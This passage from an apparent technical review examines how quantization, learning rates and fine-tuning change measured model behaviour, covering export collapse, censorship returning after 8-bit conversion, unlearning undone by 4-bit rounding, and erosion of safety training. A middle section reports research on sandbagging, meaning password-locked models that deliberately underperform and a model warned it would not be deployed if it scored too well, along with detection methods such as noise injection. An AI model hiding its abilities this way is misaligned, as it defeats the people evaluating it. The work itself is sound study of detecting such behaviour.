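| Falcon-E-1B | 0.0005 | 15.8% → 16.2% | +0.2 | 0.6% |
| BitCPM-0.5B | 0.000003125 | 36.1% → 0.4% | −23.1 | 95.3% |
| BitCPM-0.5B | 0.0001 | 26.4% → 26.6% | +0.2 | 4.0% |
| BitNet 2B-4T | 0.0001 | 58.4% → 30.9% | +7.6 | not measured |

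The Falcon-E percentages in the last column cover only codes that training had changed from zero to nonzero. At the low learning rate, training made about 4.1 million such changes, affecting roughly 0.26% of the model's codes. When Sahai and colleagues wrote the trained codes directly into the deployed model, strict accuracy was the same as before export, with a 95% interval of about ±2.7 points. This is strong evidence that the lost code changes caused the collapse.

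The collapse recurred with three new random seeds in all three models, but it depended on the training recipe. The low learning rate for Falcon-E is 160 times smaller than the 0.0005 that its developer documents. At 0.0005 the export caused no detectable loss, although the fine-tuned model scored only about 16%, so its score had little room to fall. Sahai and colleagues also detected no loss in two runs that are more informative. One used twice the low rate, and the exported Falcon-E scored 6 points higher than the model before export. The other ran for 1,200 steps at the original low rate. The risk was greatest in short runs whose weights had barely changed.

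### Lost format and lost ability

Under the lenient grader, the base Falcon-E model scored about 24% on arithmetic, fine-tuning raised this to 59%, and the export lowered it to 47%, removing about a third of the gain. The share of answers in the trained format fell much further, from 97.1% to 21.7%, so a study that used only the strict grader would have reported that the export destroyed the model's arithmetic.

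Format doesn't explain all of the lost accuracy. Sahai and colleagues scored BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, so the model didn't have to write in any format. In a separate Falcon-E run trained on BoolQ, the documented conversion still lowered accuracy by 13.5 points.

For BitNet, Microsoft's ternary model, the two graders' scores moved in opposite directions. In runs with new seeds, nearly all of its answers stopped normally before conversion, but 84–91% ran to the length limit afterward. A strict grader can mark such an answer wrong even when the calculation is right.

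A gain in score can mislead in the same way. In one BitNet run, Sahai and colleagues stored the latent values in bf16 throughout training, and every ternary code was the same at the end as at the start. Strict accuracy still rose by 56 points because the scales or non-ternary parts of the model changed. Lenient accuracy rose by only about 5 points, with an interval that included zero, so most of the apparent improvement was in how the model presented its answers.

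### Censorship that returned in R1-1776

The AI search company Perplexity fine-tuned DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 to answer questions on subjects that are politically sensitive in China, and released it as R1-1776. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested the 70-billion-parameter version in bf16 and in 8 bits. They generated several requests about each topic and counted the topic as refused if the model declined at least half of them. The 8-bit model refused ten groups of topics that the bf16 model did not.

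The difference affected users of Perplexity's public service. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the service ran the quantized model, while the company had evaluated the unquantized one during development. Perplexity had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025.

Rager and colleagues didn't compare the weights, so the cause is unknown. *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*, a forum post with replies, contains several guesses. The learned changes may have been smaller than the rounding step, or the new behavior may have been fragile enough for ordinary numerical error to break it. One commenter suggests that quantizing might push the model back toward its original state, because DeepSeek trained R1 in FP8. That explanation fits the tested model poorly, because the 70-billion-weight model is a variant of Llama-3.3-70B. The result is surprising at 8 bits,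 because the rounding steps are much finer than at 4 bits.

### Forgotten knowledge that came back

Unlearning is training meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data, such as private records or copyrighted books. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested whether unlearning survives conversion to lower precision. With unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's other knowledge, models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference. GPTQ and AWQ, two methods that use sample text to reduce quantization error, gave nearly the same 4-bit results as plain rounding.

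The scores below are for one unlearning method applied to a set of BBC news articles. They measure how much the model's answers overlap with the correct text, from 0 to 100.

| Model | Verbatim recall of targeted articles | Knowledge of targeted articles | Knowledge to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Original, 4-bit | 34.2 | 54.4 | 48.2 |
| Unlearned | 14.1 | 27.1 | 23.1 |
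| Unlearned, 8-bit | 15.3 | 29.0 | 24.5 |
| Unlearned, 4-bit | 33.8 | 50.9 | 45.8 |
| Never trained on the articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Never trained on the articles, 4-bit | 18.5 | 36.0 | 46.5 |

After 4-bit rounding, the unlearned model nearly matched the 4-bit original on all three measures. Even its score on the knowledge it was supposed to keep, which unlearning had damaged, rose from 23.1 to 45.8. Noise would more plausibly have lowered that score further. In a control model that had never trained on the articles, quantization barely changed knowledge of them.

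Zhang and colleagues attribute the recovery to rounding. Unlearning typically uses learning rates of 0.00001 or less and penalizes changes to other knowledge, so the weights hardly move. In their scheme a 4-bit step is 16 times as large as an 8-bit step, which would explain why only 4-bit rounding brought the knowledge back. Even a small change can survive if it carries a weight across a nearby rounding boundary, so their claim that a change has to exceed the step is too strict. *QUAIL* (2026) treats survival as probabilistic for this reason.

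That leaves room for another explanation, because some small changes do survive. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, argue that unlearning leaves the model in an unusually sensitive state. If rounding changes the weights by *e*, the loss changes by approximately

*g*ᵀ*e* + ½*e*ᵀ*He*,

where *g* is the gradient and *H* the curvature. Along the two random directions they plotted, the loss that measures forgetting curved much more sharply than the loss on other text. On this view, almost any disturbance as large as 4-bit rounding could end the forgetting, whether or not it returned individual weights to their old values.

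The close match with the 4-bit original favors the rounding explanation. It doesn't rule out sensitivity to noise, because the old knowledge could still be in the weights and reappear once noise disrupts whatever was suppressing it. Adding random noise of the same size as the rounding error would help distinguish the two explanations.

The proposed remedies don't settle the question either. Zhang and colleagues used higher learning rates and trained only the parts of the model most relevant to the targeted data. With one method applied to the Harry Potter books, this lowered the 4-bit model's verbatim recall score from 75.6 to 16.4, but it also lowered the score for knowledge the model was meant to keep from 51.3 to 35.5. Larger weight changes are more likely to survive rounding, but higher learning rates may also make the model less sensitive to disturbance.

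*Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) measured the share of edited weights whose 4-bit value changes, and found that larger edits in a few layers survive rounding better than small edits spread across the model. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) sets a minimum size for each edit so that the weight crosses into a different NF4 interval. This crossing is mathematically guaranteed for only about 65% of the weights in the edited layers, because NF4's outer levels are farther apart.

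### Does quantization weaken safety training?

Quantization can also weaken general safety training, but the size of the effect depends on the conversion method. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits, a harsher test than rounding weights alone. For Llama 3.1 8B, they compared the results with the model before and after the training that made it a safer assistant:

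| Version | SafetyBench accuracy | Average on 11 general tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before assistant training, 16-bit | 50.3 | 67.2 |
| After assistant training, 16-bit | 62.6 | 68.0 |
| Plain 4-bit rounding | 37.5 | 34.9 |
| OSTQuant, 4-bit | 57.5 | 65.3 |
| With added safety objective, 4-bit | 60.1 | 65.5 |

Plain rounding broke the model as a whole, as heavy noise does. OSTQuant, the best existing method in the comparison, kept most of the general ability but lost about 5 of the 12 safety points that training had added. Wee and colleagues changed the goal of the conversion to pull the quantized model's predictions toward those of the trained assistant and push them away from those of the earlier model. This recovered about half of the lost safety points without safety data. The improvement was smaller on Llama 2 (0.8 points) and Qwen2 (0.3 points). SafetyBench uses multiple-choice questions,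 so it doesn't directly measure whether a model would refuse a harmful request.

Conversion can even restore safety that earlier fine-tuning had weakened. In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on ordinary instructions mixed with varying shares of harmful examples. They then quantized it to 8 bits, choosing the scales and other settings so that harmful and harmless requests would again produce distinct internal activations. The average rate of harmful answers fell from 37.3% to 7.6%, while accuracy on the fine-tuning tasks fell by less than one point. Optimizing for distinct activations probably caused most of the drop in harmful answers. However, the main comparison left the other defenses at higher precision and didn't include an ordinary 8-bit conversion, so it can't show the effect of rounding alone.

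Conversions without an added safety objective gave uneven results. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) compared a bf16 version of Qwen3-4B with three quantized versions on 300 prompts per test. The first two rows show success on harmless requests, and the last two show how often the model complied with requests it should have refused.

| Test | bf16 | 8-bit | AWQ | Plain 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
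| Explicit instructions | 83.3% | 80.3% | 77.7% | 82.3% |
| Real user requests | 66.0% | 62.7% | 62.3% | 57.7% |
| Deceptive requests | 42.7% | 47.0% | 45.3% | 53.7% |
| Harmful requests | 14.7% | 13.3% | 11.0% | 19.0% |

Compliance with deceptive requests rose by 11 points under plain 4-bit rounding, while the model followed explicit instructions almost as well as before. AWQ slightly lowered compliance with harmful requests. With 300 prompts, differences of three or four points could easily be due to chance, so the rise in compliance with deceptive requests is the only clear safety effect in the table. Scores on multiple-choice tests of bias, truthfulness and ethics fell no more than scores on general knowledge and reasoning.

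Plain 4-bit rounding made the smaller Qwen3-1.7B appear less safe partly because it made the model less coherent. Its measured compliance with harmful requests rose from 56.7% to 77.6%, but its share of incoherent, repetitive answers also rose, from 3% to 42%, and its score on a programming test fell from 41.5% to 9.2%. In one example, when asked for an insult, the model repeated variations of a sentence about "insinuating".

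None of these experiments tested safety training on a base model already quantized to 4 bits, where the model can adapt to the rounding as it learns.

### Learning-rate decay and later quantization error

The learning rate affects how well a model tolerates rounding, even when the trained changes are large enough to survive it. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, quantized hundreds of checkpoints from open language models, mostly from their initial training. They measured the damage as

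(loss after quantization / loss before quantization) − 1.

SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, was trained at a constant learning rate for about 10 trillion tokens. The damage from 4-bit quantization rose early and then stayed fairly level for most of that time. When the developers lowered the learning rate at the end, the full-precision model improved, but the damage from quantization rose sharply. In the OLMo2 models, the damage similarly rose gradually while the learning rate fell slowly, then steeply when it fell fast.

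Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues tested whether longer training explained the rise, as earlier studies had suggested. They trained a small model with 160 million weights on up to 100 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate at several points. Quantization did similar damage after each decay, regardless of how much text the model had seen. Higher peak learning rates also produced models that were easier to quantize, even when their full-precision losses were similar.

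Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues hypothesize that a falling learning rate lets the model settle into a more sharply curved region of the loss, where the same rounding error does more harm. Their evidence is correlational but agrees with this. Curvature rose as the learning rate fell, and in runs with lower learning rates, quantization moved the weights a shorter distance but raised the loss more.

Averaging several checkpoints from training at a constant learning rate could partly replace learning-rate decay. The averaged model had a higher loss at full precision than the models trained with decay, but a lower loss after 3-bit quantization.

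Among SmolLM3's later training stages, training on reasoning data increased the damage from 3-bit rounding, while supervised fine-tuning and preference training reduced it. These results describe overall loss and benchmark accuracy, so they don't show whether a particular trained behavior survived. A low learning rate during fine-tuning makes learned changes easier to round away and may also leave the model more sensitive to rounding error.

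One run in the paper's appendix, Amber-7B trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, doesn't fit the general pattern. Its full-precision loss spiked briefly and recovered, but the damage from 4-bit quantization rose sharply. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues could not identify the cause. They quantized the saved checkpoints only for testing, so 4-bit rounding cannot have caused the original spike. But someone who tested only the 4-bit copies could have seen a loss of ability that lasted longer than the full-precision model's.

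## What else makes ability fall, recover or jump during fine-tuning?

Rounding is one of several things that can make a model's measured ability fall, recover or jump during fine-tuning. New training data can temporarily disrupt old skills. A high learning rate can suppress a skill, which a few examples can then restore, and a little training can bring out an ability that earlier training had hidden. Scores on a short test can also drop or spike when the model has barely changed.

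### The stability gap

Neural networks tend to forget old tasks when they train on new ones. A common remedy, experience replay, mixes stored examples of the old tasks into the new training data. Researchers usually tested the network only after it had finished each task. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, tested image classifiers after every training step. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell sharply when a new task began and then partly recovered. They named this temporary loss the stability gap.

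One of their networks learned to recognize 100 kinds of image in 20 successive tasks. Its accuracy across all the tasks averaged 32.9% at the end of training, but the lowest accuracy that each earlier task had reached during training averaged 0.5%. The steepest drop in a task's accuracy within ten training steps averaged 57 points. The gap was wider when successive tasks were less alike, and it also appeared with methods that penalize changes to the network instead of replaying old examples.

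De Lange and colleagues explain the gap by the balance between the old task's gradient and the new task's. When training on the old task ends, its loss is near a minimum, so its gradient is close to zero. The first steps on the new data therefore follow the new task's gradient almost entirely. The old task's gradient grows only once the weights have moved far enough to damage the old skill, and it then pulls them back.

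A model with two weights shows the effect. Suppose the old skill works when *x* and *y* are equal, and the new skill works when *x* is 1. The combined loss is

½(*x* − *y*)² + ½(*x* − 1)²,

and both weights start at 0. At first only *x* moves, because only the new task has a gradient. Once *x* differs from *y*, the old task pulls *y* after it. With small steps, the difference between the two weights grows to about 0.27 and then shrinks to zero as both approach 1. The old skill gets worse and recovers, even though the loss includes it throughout and the final weights suit both tasks perfectly. Halving the learning rate doubles the number of steps this takes but hardly changes the peak.

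Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, found the same thing in real networks. They trained an image classifier on five tasks in turn while continuing to train on all the data from earlier tasks. Accuracy on the first task still dropped severely whenever a new task began, so incomplete replay can't be the whole cause. They argue that the network could probably reach the same final weights by a route that avoids these drops, but their attempt to steer the updates that way brought no clear and consistent benefit.

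Language models show a similar dip. In *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024) continued pre-training OpenLlama-3B on 50 billion tokens of medical text and tested it every 5 billion tokens. Its average score on four medical tests fell over the first 5 billion tokens, then rose above its starting level. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion weights, showed the same pattern, as did the 410-million-weight Pythia model on ten common-sense tests during further training on general web pages.

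OpenLlama's perplexity on medical text fell steadily throughout, so the model was getting better at predicting medical text while its medical test scores were falling. Guo and colleagues suggest that it was learning medicine but temporarily losing some of its ability to follow the instructions in a test question. OpenLlama's common-sense scores also dipped and recovered, which is consistent with this explanation. Guo and colleagues also note that the upper layers, which they associate with task skills, changed relatively little at first. This is weaker evidence, because relative changes also depend on how large the weights are, and optimizers such as Adam rescale the gradients.

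Mixing the medical text with general text in proportions close to those of the original training data made the dip smaller. Repeating a smaller set of medical text several times also sped up the recovery. Changes to the data alone can therefore affect how far ability falls and how quickly it recovers.

Fine-tuning a chat model on a narrow set of examples is a similar change of data, so an early dip that later reverses would be unsurprising in both QLoRA and 16-bit LoRA. Without a 16-bit curve for comparison, a QLoRA curve gives little reason to attribute the dip to the 4-bit base.

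### High learning rates can suppress an ability

Safety researchers sometimes give a model a flaw on purpose and then test which kinds of training remove it. In one set of experiments, mostly on Qwen3-235B, researchers trained such models with rank-8 LoRA adapters at learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.001. In the simplest case, the prompt told the model to mention elephants if a flag was 0 and cats if it was 1, and obeying the flag stood in for the flaw. The researchers trained only on prompts with the flag at 0, using answers that mentioned elephants, and checked whether the model began to mention elephants when the flag was 1 too.

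High learning rates removed the flaw far more efficiently than low ones. If a high rate needed 100 steps, a rate ten times lower could need more than 6,000, rather than the roughly 1,000 one might expect. In some settings the gap was even larger. The number of steps needed varied by up to about a factor of four between repeated runs, which is too little to explain the difference.

At learning rates of 0.0005 and above, many of the models did worse on Olympiad problems, which test reasoning, and on tests of following instructions. Further training on about 40 good answers, from either a weaker model or the same model before the high-rate training, often restored most of the score without bringing back much of the flaw. For the elephant model, the researchers used ten training steps with four Olympiad answers in each. A model is unlikely to learn Olympiad mathematics from 40 answers, so the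 ability was probably still there. The researchers tentatively drew the same conclusion.

In a chart of scores over time, this would look like a sudden collapse followed by a sudden recovery. The learning rate caused the collapse, and a small change in the data caused the recovery.

The dead zone can also make training disproportionately slow at low learning rates. By Chen and colleagues' rule for direct bf16 updates, a rate ten times lower would need about 100 times as many steps. The dead zone is a less likely explanation here because the researchers trained LoRA adapters, which mostly avoid it. But a slow run at a low learning rate looks much the same whether or not the dead zone is the cause.

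### Weak-sample unlocking

Training on bad answers can make a model better. Researchers found this while studying sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. They used password-locked models, which had learned to perform well only when the prompt contained a certain password.

The main experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers started with DeepSeekMath-RL 7B, a model that is good at mathematics.
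2. They trained it to keep solving problems when it saw the password and otherwise to imitate the answers of a much weaker model.
3. They took the weaker model's answers to two problems and trained the locked model on those two answers alone for 200 steps.

The last step only repeats the kind of poor answer the locked model already gave. Yet the model's score without the password rose substantially on 100 problems from the MATH test. The researchers called this weak-sample unlocking.

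Random changes to the weights do not seem to have broken the lock. Adding Gaussian noise did not raise the score, and neither did scaling all the weights up or down. Sixteen copies of the model, each trained on a different set of four poor answers, all improved, and so did a model made by averaging their weights. Random disturbances would mostly cancel in an average, so the copies had probably moved in a shared direction. One model trained on all 64 answers improved less.

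The password was not essential, since models that had only learned to imitate a weaker model responded in the same way. Another possible explanation was that memorizing two answers makes a model favor its most predictable output, which might be the correct one. But the effect was just as strong in a model also trained on more predictable poor answers.

The best-supported explanation is that even a poor answer contains some tokens that a good mathematician would write, and the model can predict those tokens better by using its hidden skill. When the researchers left such tokens out of the training, the effect shrank by about half. The effect was also larger when the poor answers came from a somewhat better model, whose answers would contain more of these tokens. The half that remained after the tokens were removed has no good explanation.

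Weak-sample unlocking doesn't happen in every model. It was much weaker in a model that started from DeepSeek's coding model, and similar training did not reduce GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. The researchers describe the work as preliminary. A small rise in a single run on 100 test problems would be weak evidence, but they saw the effect in several models and on several tasks.

Precision could matter here because the learning rate was only 0.0000015, but the researchers don't report the number format. If the weights were in bf16 without an fp32 copy, more than 90% of them would probably have stayed unchanged, judging by Shiromani's measurements at nearby rates. That would change which weights were responsible for the effect, although nothing in the results suggests that rounding caused it.

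Training on correct answers works even better. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained models on a single correct demonstration of a task, repeated many times. This restored the full performance of every password-locked model they tried it on. One model gained about 35 points on hacking challenges, compared with only 13 when it was given its password. Models that were not sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) sometimes improved too, by 10 points in two cases, so a jump after a little training does not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

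### Random noise in the weights

Noise usually makes a model worse, but it can help one that has been told or trained to fail. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added Gaussian noise to models' weights because they thought it might disrupt the underperformance before it damaged the skill. They tried about 100 strengths of noise, up to a standard deviation of 0.01, with five random patterns. They divided the best score by the score without noise.

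| Model and test | How it underperformed | Ratio when underperforming | Ratio when trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge | told to in the prompt | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Mistral-7B, hazardous knowledge | told to in the prompt | 2.48 | 1.05 |
| Mistral-7B, hazardous knowledge | password-locked | 3.12 | 1.01 |
| DeepSeek-7B, GSM8K | password-locked | 5.00 | 1.00 |

In another test, Mistral Large read a note warning that it would not be deployed if it did too well at mathematics. It solved 67% of 30 problems, and two of the noisy versions solved all 30.

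The ratios overstate the typical effect of noise because each one uses the best of several hundred scores. An average draw of noise may have little effect even when the best draw has a large one, which may be why Tice and colleagues found large gains in a password-locked DeepSeek model while the researchers who discovered weak-sample unlocking found none in theirs.

Later results were weaker. Taylor and colleagues used a similar method on two models that teammates had trained to evade detection. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where the models underperformed and 1.04 on tasks where they did not. Scores often rose even after the team had unlocked the models with their passwords.

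Ordinary models can gain from noise too. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Random changes raised scores on a given task more often in larger models. Changes that helped one task tended to hurt others, and part of the gain came from better formatting of the answers. A higher score under noise can therefore come from a lucky change or better formatting, not only from a hidden skill.

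### Does rounding act like random noise?

Rounding also disturbs the weights, so storing a deliberately weakened model in 4 bits might raise its score. For the example weight near 0.02, NF4 rounding errors are typically about 0.002, which is comparable to the noise that worked best for two of the models in *Noise Injection*, with standard deviations of 0.0004 and 0.0012. This remains a hypothesis, because those experiments added random noise and did not test rounding as a source of noise. The Llama-3.1-70B model that Tice and colleagues tested also counts against a simple version of the hypothesis, because it was already quantized and still underperformed when told to. Random noise then doubled its score on hazardous knowledge.

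Two experiments have compared rounding with random noise of the same size, although they measured a preference and refusals, not a hidden ability. In *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, Masud and Shefa (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on number sequences written by a model that had been told to love pandas. The sequences never mentioned pandas, but the trained models picked up the preference. When asked for a favorite animal, they gave "panda" a probability of 53–56%, compared with about 17% for models trained on neutral sequences.

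Masud and Shefa then converted the models to 4 bits with two methods, HQQ and NF4. HQQ raised the probability to 61–67%, while NF4 lowered it to 28–30%, although their rounding errors differed in size by only about 4%. The pattern of the errors mattered more than their size. Gaussian noise of the same size as HQQ's error never raised the preference, and lowered it by 1 to 22 points depending on the draw. When they shuffled HQQ's errors among neighboring weights, the preference ranged from about a fifth to one and a half times its original strength.

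Both methods preserved more than 99% of the fine-tuning's weight changes along their original direction, so NF4 weakened the preference without erasing the changes behind it. Models trained on text that openly praised pandas were much more stable, but they had also trained for far fewer steps, so their stability may come from smaller weight changes rather than from the openness of the text.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found a similar difference in refusals. Plain 4-bit rounding reduced Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's refusals, by 10.3 points. It made Qwen2.5-3B 6.2 points more likely to continue a harmful answer that had already begun. Random errors of the same size shifted these rates by up to several points in either direction, but their average effect was close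 to zero. Reversing the sign of the actual rounding error reversed the effect, and scaling the error changed the effect nearly in proportion.

Rounding is therefore a poor substitute for random noise, at least for these behaviors. Each 4-bit conversion shifts a model in a specific direction, which could restore a hidden ability or suppress it further. The comparison applies to models converted after training, not to QLoRA, which trains the adapter on an already rounded base.

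Compression and random damage tend to remove the same skills first. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, damaged eight models with random noise, deletions and standard compression methods, and tested them on 16 short-answer tasks. Within a model, the tasks failed in nearly the same order under compression as under random damage, with a correlation of 0.875. Tasks failed early if the undamaged model only narrowly preferred the right answer. The order did not hold for long answers, and under GPTQ it did not carry over from one model to another. For short answers, then, the early failure of a fragile skill is weak evidence of whether rounding or something else did the damage.

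### Drops that come from the test

Even a model that never changes will get varying scores on a short test. If its true accuracy is *p* and the test has *n* independent questions, the standard error of its score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With 100 questions and a true accuracy of 50%, this is 5 points. A score of 40% or lower then has a probability of about 2.8%, which seems small for a single test. But suppose a researcher tests 20 checkpoints, each on a new set of 100 questions. The chance that at least one scores 40% or lower is

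1 − (1 − 0.028)²⁰,

or about 44%. The chance that at least one falls strictly below 40% is about 30%. Counting upward spikes as well, the chance that some checkpoint is at least 10 points off in either direction is about 69%.

After such a drop, the next checkpoint's score will probably be near 50% again, so the chart shows a fall and a recovery even though the model's ability didn't change. With 400 questions per checkpoint, the chance of a false 10-point drop somewhere in the run is below 0.1%.

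Most researchers reuse the same questions at every checkpoint, which makes scores steadier. If a share *c* of the answers to *n* questions switches between right and wrong, and both directions are equally likely, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about √(*c*/*n*). With 100 questions and 10% of answers switching, this is about 3 points, compared with 7 for two separate sets of questions.

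Ten percent is a realistic figure for refusals. Kaya converted three small models to 8 bits, which hardly affected how well they predicted text. Between 3% and 10% of the labels for harmful content changed, but the overall rates moved by no more than 1.2 points. A different answer to one question is therefore weak evidence that a model has gained or lost anything.

Formatting errors are another source of false drops in measured ability. Wang and Bagci asked damaged models to write each answer twice in a fixed template. At moderate damage, 83% of the errors broke the template, and 79% of those still contained the correct answer. When the models only had to write the answer once, they got 69% of the failed items right. A larger test wouldn't remove this problem, because the same formatting error can recur on every question.

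Choosing the best result afterwards makes noise look like improvement. In the single-demonstration experiments, Taylor and colleagues picked the training epoch with the largest improvement. This choice could have contributed to the 10-point gains in models with no hidden ability, but gains of 35 points are far too large for it to explain.

### What each cause predicts

The explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when a researcher changes one condition and repeats the run. The predictions below follow from the mechanisms, and few experiments have tested them side by side. "Higher precision" means more bits where the rounding in question occurs.

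| Cause | Higher precision | Lower learning rate | Different training data | Larger test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed error in a 4-bit base | The whole curve shifts, usually upward | Starting score stays the same | Examples that use the damaged skill help repair it | Gap remains |
| Updates lost in 16-bit weights, or a lagging served copy | Changes appear sooner | Longer plateaus | Little direct effect | Plateau remains |
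| Conversion after training | The drop disappears when the unconverted checkpoint is tested | Conversion erases more of what the model learned | No effect on a finished checkpoint | Drop remains |
| Stability gap | Little change | The dip lasts for more steps | The dip shrinks if new data resemble the old | Dip remains |
| Learning rate too high | Little change, unless rounding had been discarding updates | The drop shrinks or disappears | A few good answers restore the score | Drop remains |
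| Weak-sample unlocking | Little change if the updates already survived rounding | Slower jump | The jump shrinks with more poor answers | Jump remains |
| Random noise in the weights | No change if the same noise is added | No effect on a finished checkpoint | Larger gains if the model learned to underperform | Average effect remains, but the best of many draws looks less impressive |
| Test noise | Dips and spikes move at random | Dips and spikes move at random | Dips and spikes move at random | Dips and spikes shrink in proportion to 1/√*n* |

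## Does 4-bit fine-tuning change the outcome of safety experiments?

Four-bit fine-tuning may change how much safety a model loses in training, but most direct comparisons show differences of only a few points, and not always in the same direction. The damage is much clearer at 3 and 2 bits. Researchers have also suggested that 4-bit weights affect emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. No experiment appears to have tested this by comparing otherwise identical 4-bit and 16-bit runs.

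### Does fine-tuning erode safety more in quantized models?

Fine-tuning can undo safety training at any precision. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, and the model then followed nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction datasets such as Alpaca also weakened refusals, though less. A loss of safety after a QLoRA run is therefore weak evidence that the 4-bit base is responsible, unless a matching 16-bit run loses less.

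Comparisons between kinds of quantization can confuse the effects of quantization with those of fine-tuning. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) concludes from earlier work that quantization-aware training, in which a model trains while quantized, tends to reduce safety, while the results for post-training quantization are mixed. According to Le (2026), in *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, one of the studies behind this view counted QLoRA as quantization-aware training. QLoRA models get extra fine-tuning, which post-training quantization doesn't require, so the fine-tuning alone could explain why they are less safe.

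*Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), makes the most direct claim that precision matters. It reports that quantized models lose their safety training much more easily during fine-tuning than full-precision models do, and attributes this to quantization error acting in two stages:

1. **An initial safety shift.** Rounding changes the model's safety behavior before the first training step.
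2. **A distorted optimization path.** Training then follows a different route from the one it would have taken at full precision.

Both stages are plausible, since a 4-bit base shifts the starting point and changes the gradients. But the first stage can produce a large gap after training without any help from the second. Suppose the probability that a model complies with a harmful request is

1/(1 + *e*ᵐ),

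where *m* measures how strongly its output favors refusal. A 16-bit model with *m* = 6 complies 0.25% of the time. If 4-bit rounding lowers *m* to 5, the rate is still only 0.67%, which a safety test would hardly detect. If fine-tuning then lowers *m* by 6 in both models, the 16-bit model complies 50% of the time and the 4-bit model 73%. Training had the same effect on *m* in both models, but the gap between them grew from 0.4 points to 23.

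The paper's remedy, Explicit-Safety Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning (ExSQF), addresses each stage separately. It initializes the adapter by combining the quantization error with a projection onto a "safety matrix", and a refinement step after training corrects deviations in the optimization path. The initialization resembles that of LoftQ, which also uses the adapter to offset rounding error, but ExSQF gives special weight to safety.

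ExSQF restored safety better than an existing safety-preserving method applied at full precision, and it largely preserved the model's performance on its task. This suggests that ExSQF probably adds safety of its own as well as undoing rounding damage, so its success is weaker evidence about what caused the safety loss. In Le's experiments, SafeLoRA, an older method that projects adapter weights onto directions associated with safety, cut the rate of successful harmful requests to 0.19% both with and without quantization.

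### Safety at 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how the loss of safety depends on the number of bits. The researchers fine-tuned two chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct, with QLoRA and with an 8-bit version of it. The training sets were ordinary conversations, ten non-toxic examples that taught the model to obey every instruction, and ten harmful requests with harmful answers. They tested the models on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions. The attack success rate is the percentage of these that the model carried out. Before fine-tuning, it was 0.3% for Llama and 9.2% for Gemma.

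| Model | Training data | 8-bit | 4-bit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Ordinary conversation | 41.7 | 42.3 | 0.6 |
| Llama | Obedience | 76.7 | 83.4 | 6.7 |
| Llama | Harmful answers | 83.2 | 85.3 | 2.1 |
| Gemma | Ordinary conversation | 37.1 | 39.4 | 2.3 |
| Gemma | Obedience | 64.0 | 68.6 | 4.6 |
| Gemma | Harmful answers | 58.9 | 61.3 | 2.4 |

The 4-bit model was less safe in all six pairs. With about 500 test prompts, the difference between two scores has a standard error of two to three points, so only the largest gap is distinguishable from noise on its own. Because all six gaps are in the same direction, precision probably has a small effect. The sizes of the gaps are less certain, because the paper's text and table differ by 12 points for another 4-bit method trained on the harmful answers.

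Rounding did far more harm below 4 bits. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama on ordinary conversation with QLoRA, the attack success rate rose from 42.3% at 4 bits to 67.3% at 3 bits and 82.0% at 2 bits. Three other quantization methods also lost 8 to 12 points of safety between 4 and 3 bits. Some of the increase may come from broken models, which can fail to refuse without giving a useful harmful answer. This is plausible at 2 bits, because QLoRA on a 2-bit Llama 2 failed to converge in the LoftQ experiments. Chen and colleagues checked some of their 4-bit and 8-bit results with a classifier that judges whether an answer is harmful, and the rates changed by less than one point.

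The training method mattered more than the choice between 4 and 8 bits. After training on ordinary conversation, attacks on the 4-bit Llama model succeeded 42.3% of the time with QLoRA and 16.9% of the time with LLM-QAT, which trains all of a model's weights while simulating quantization. Both methods used 4 bits, so precision can't explain the 25-point gap.

### Comparisons with 16-bit fine-tuning

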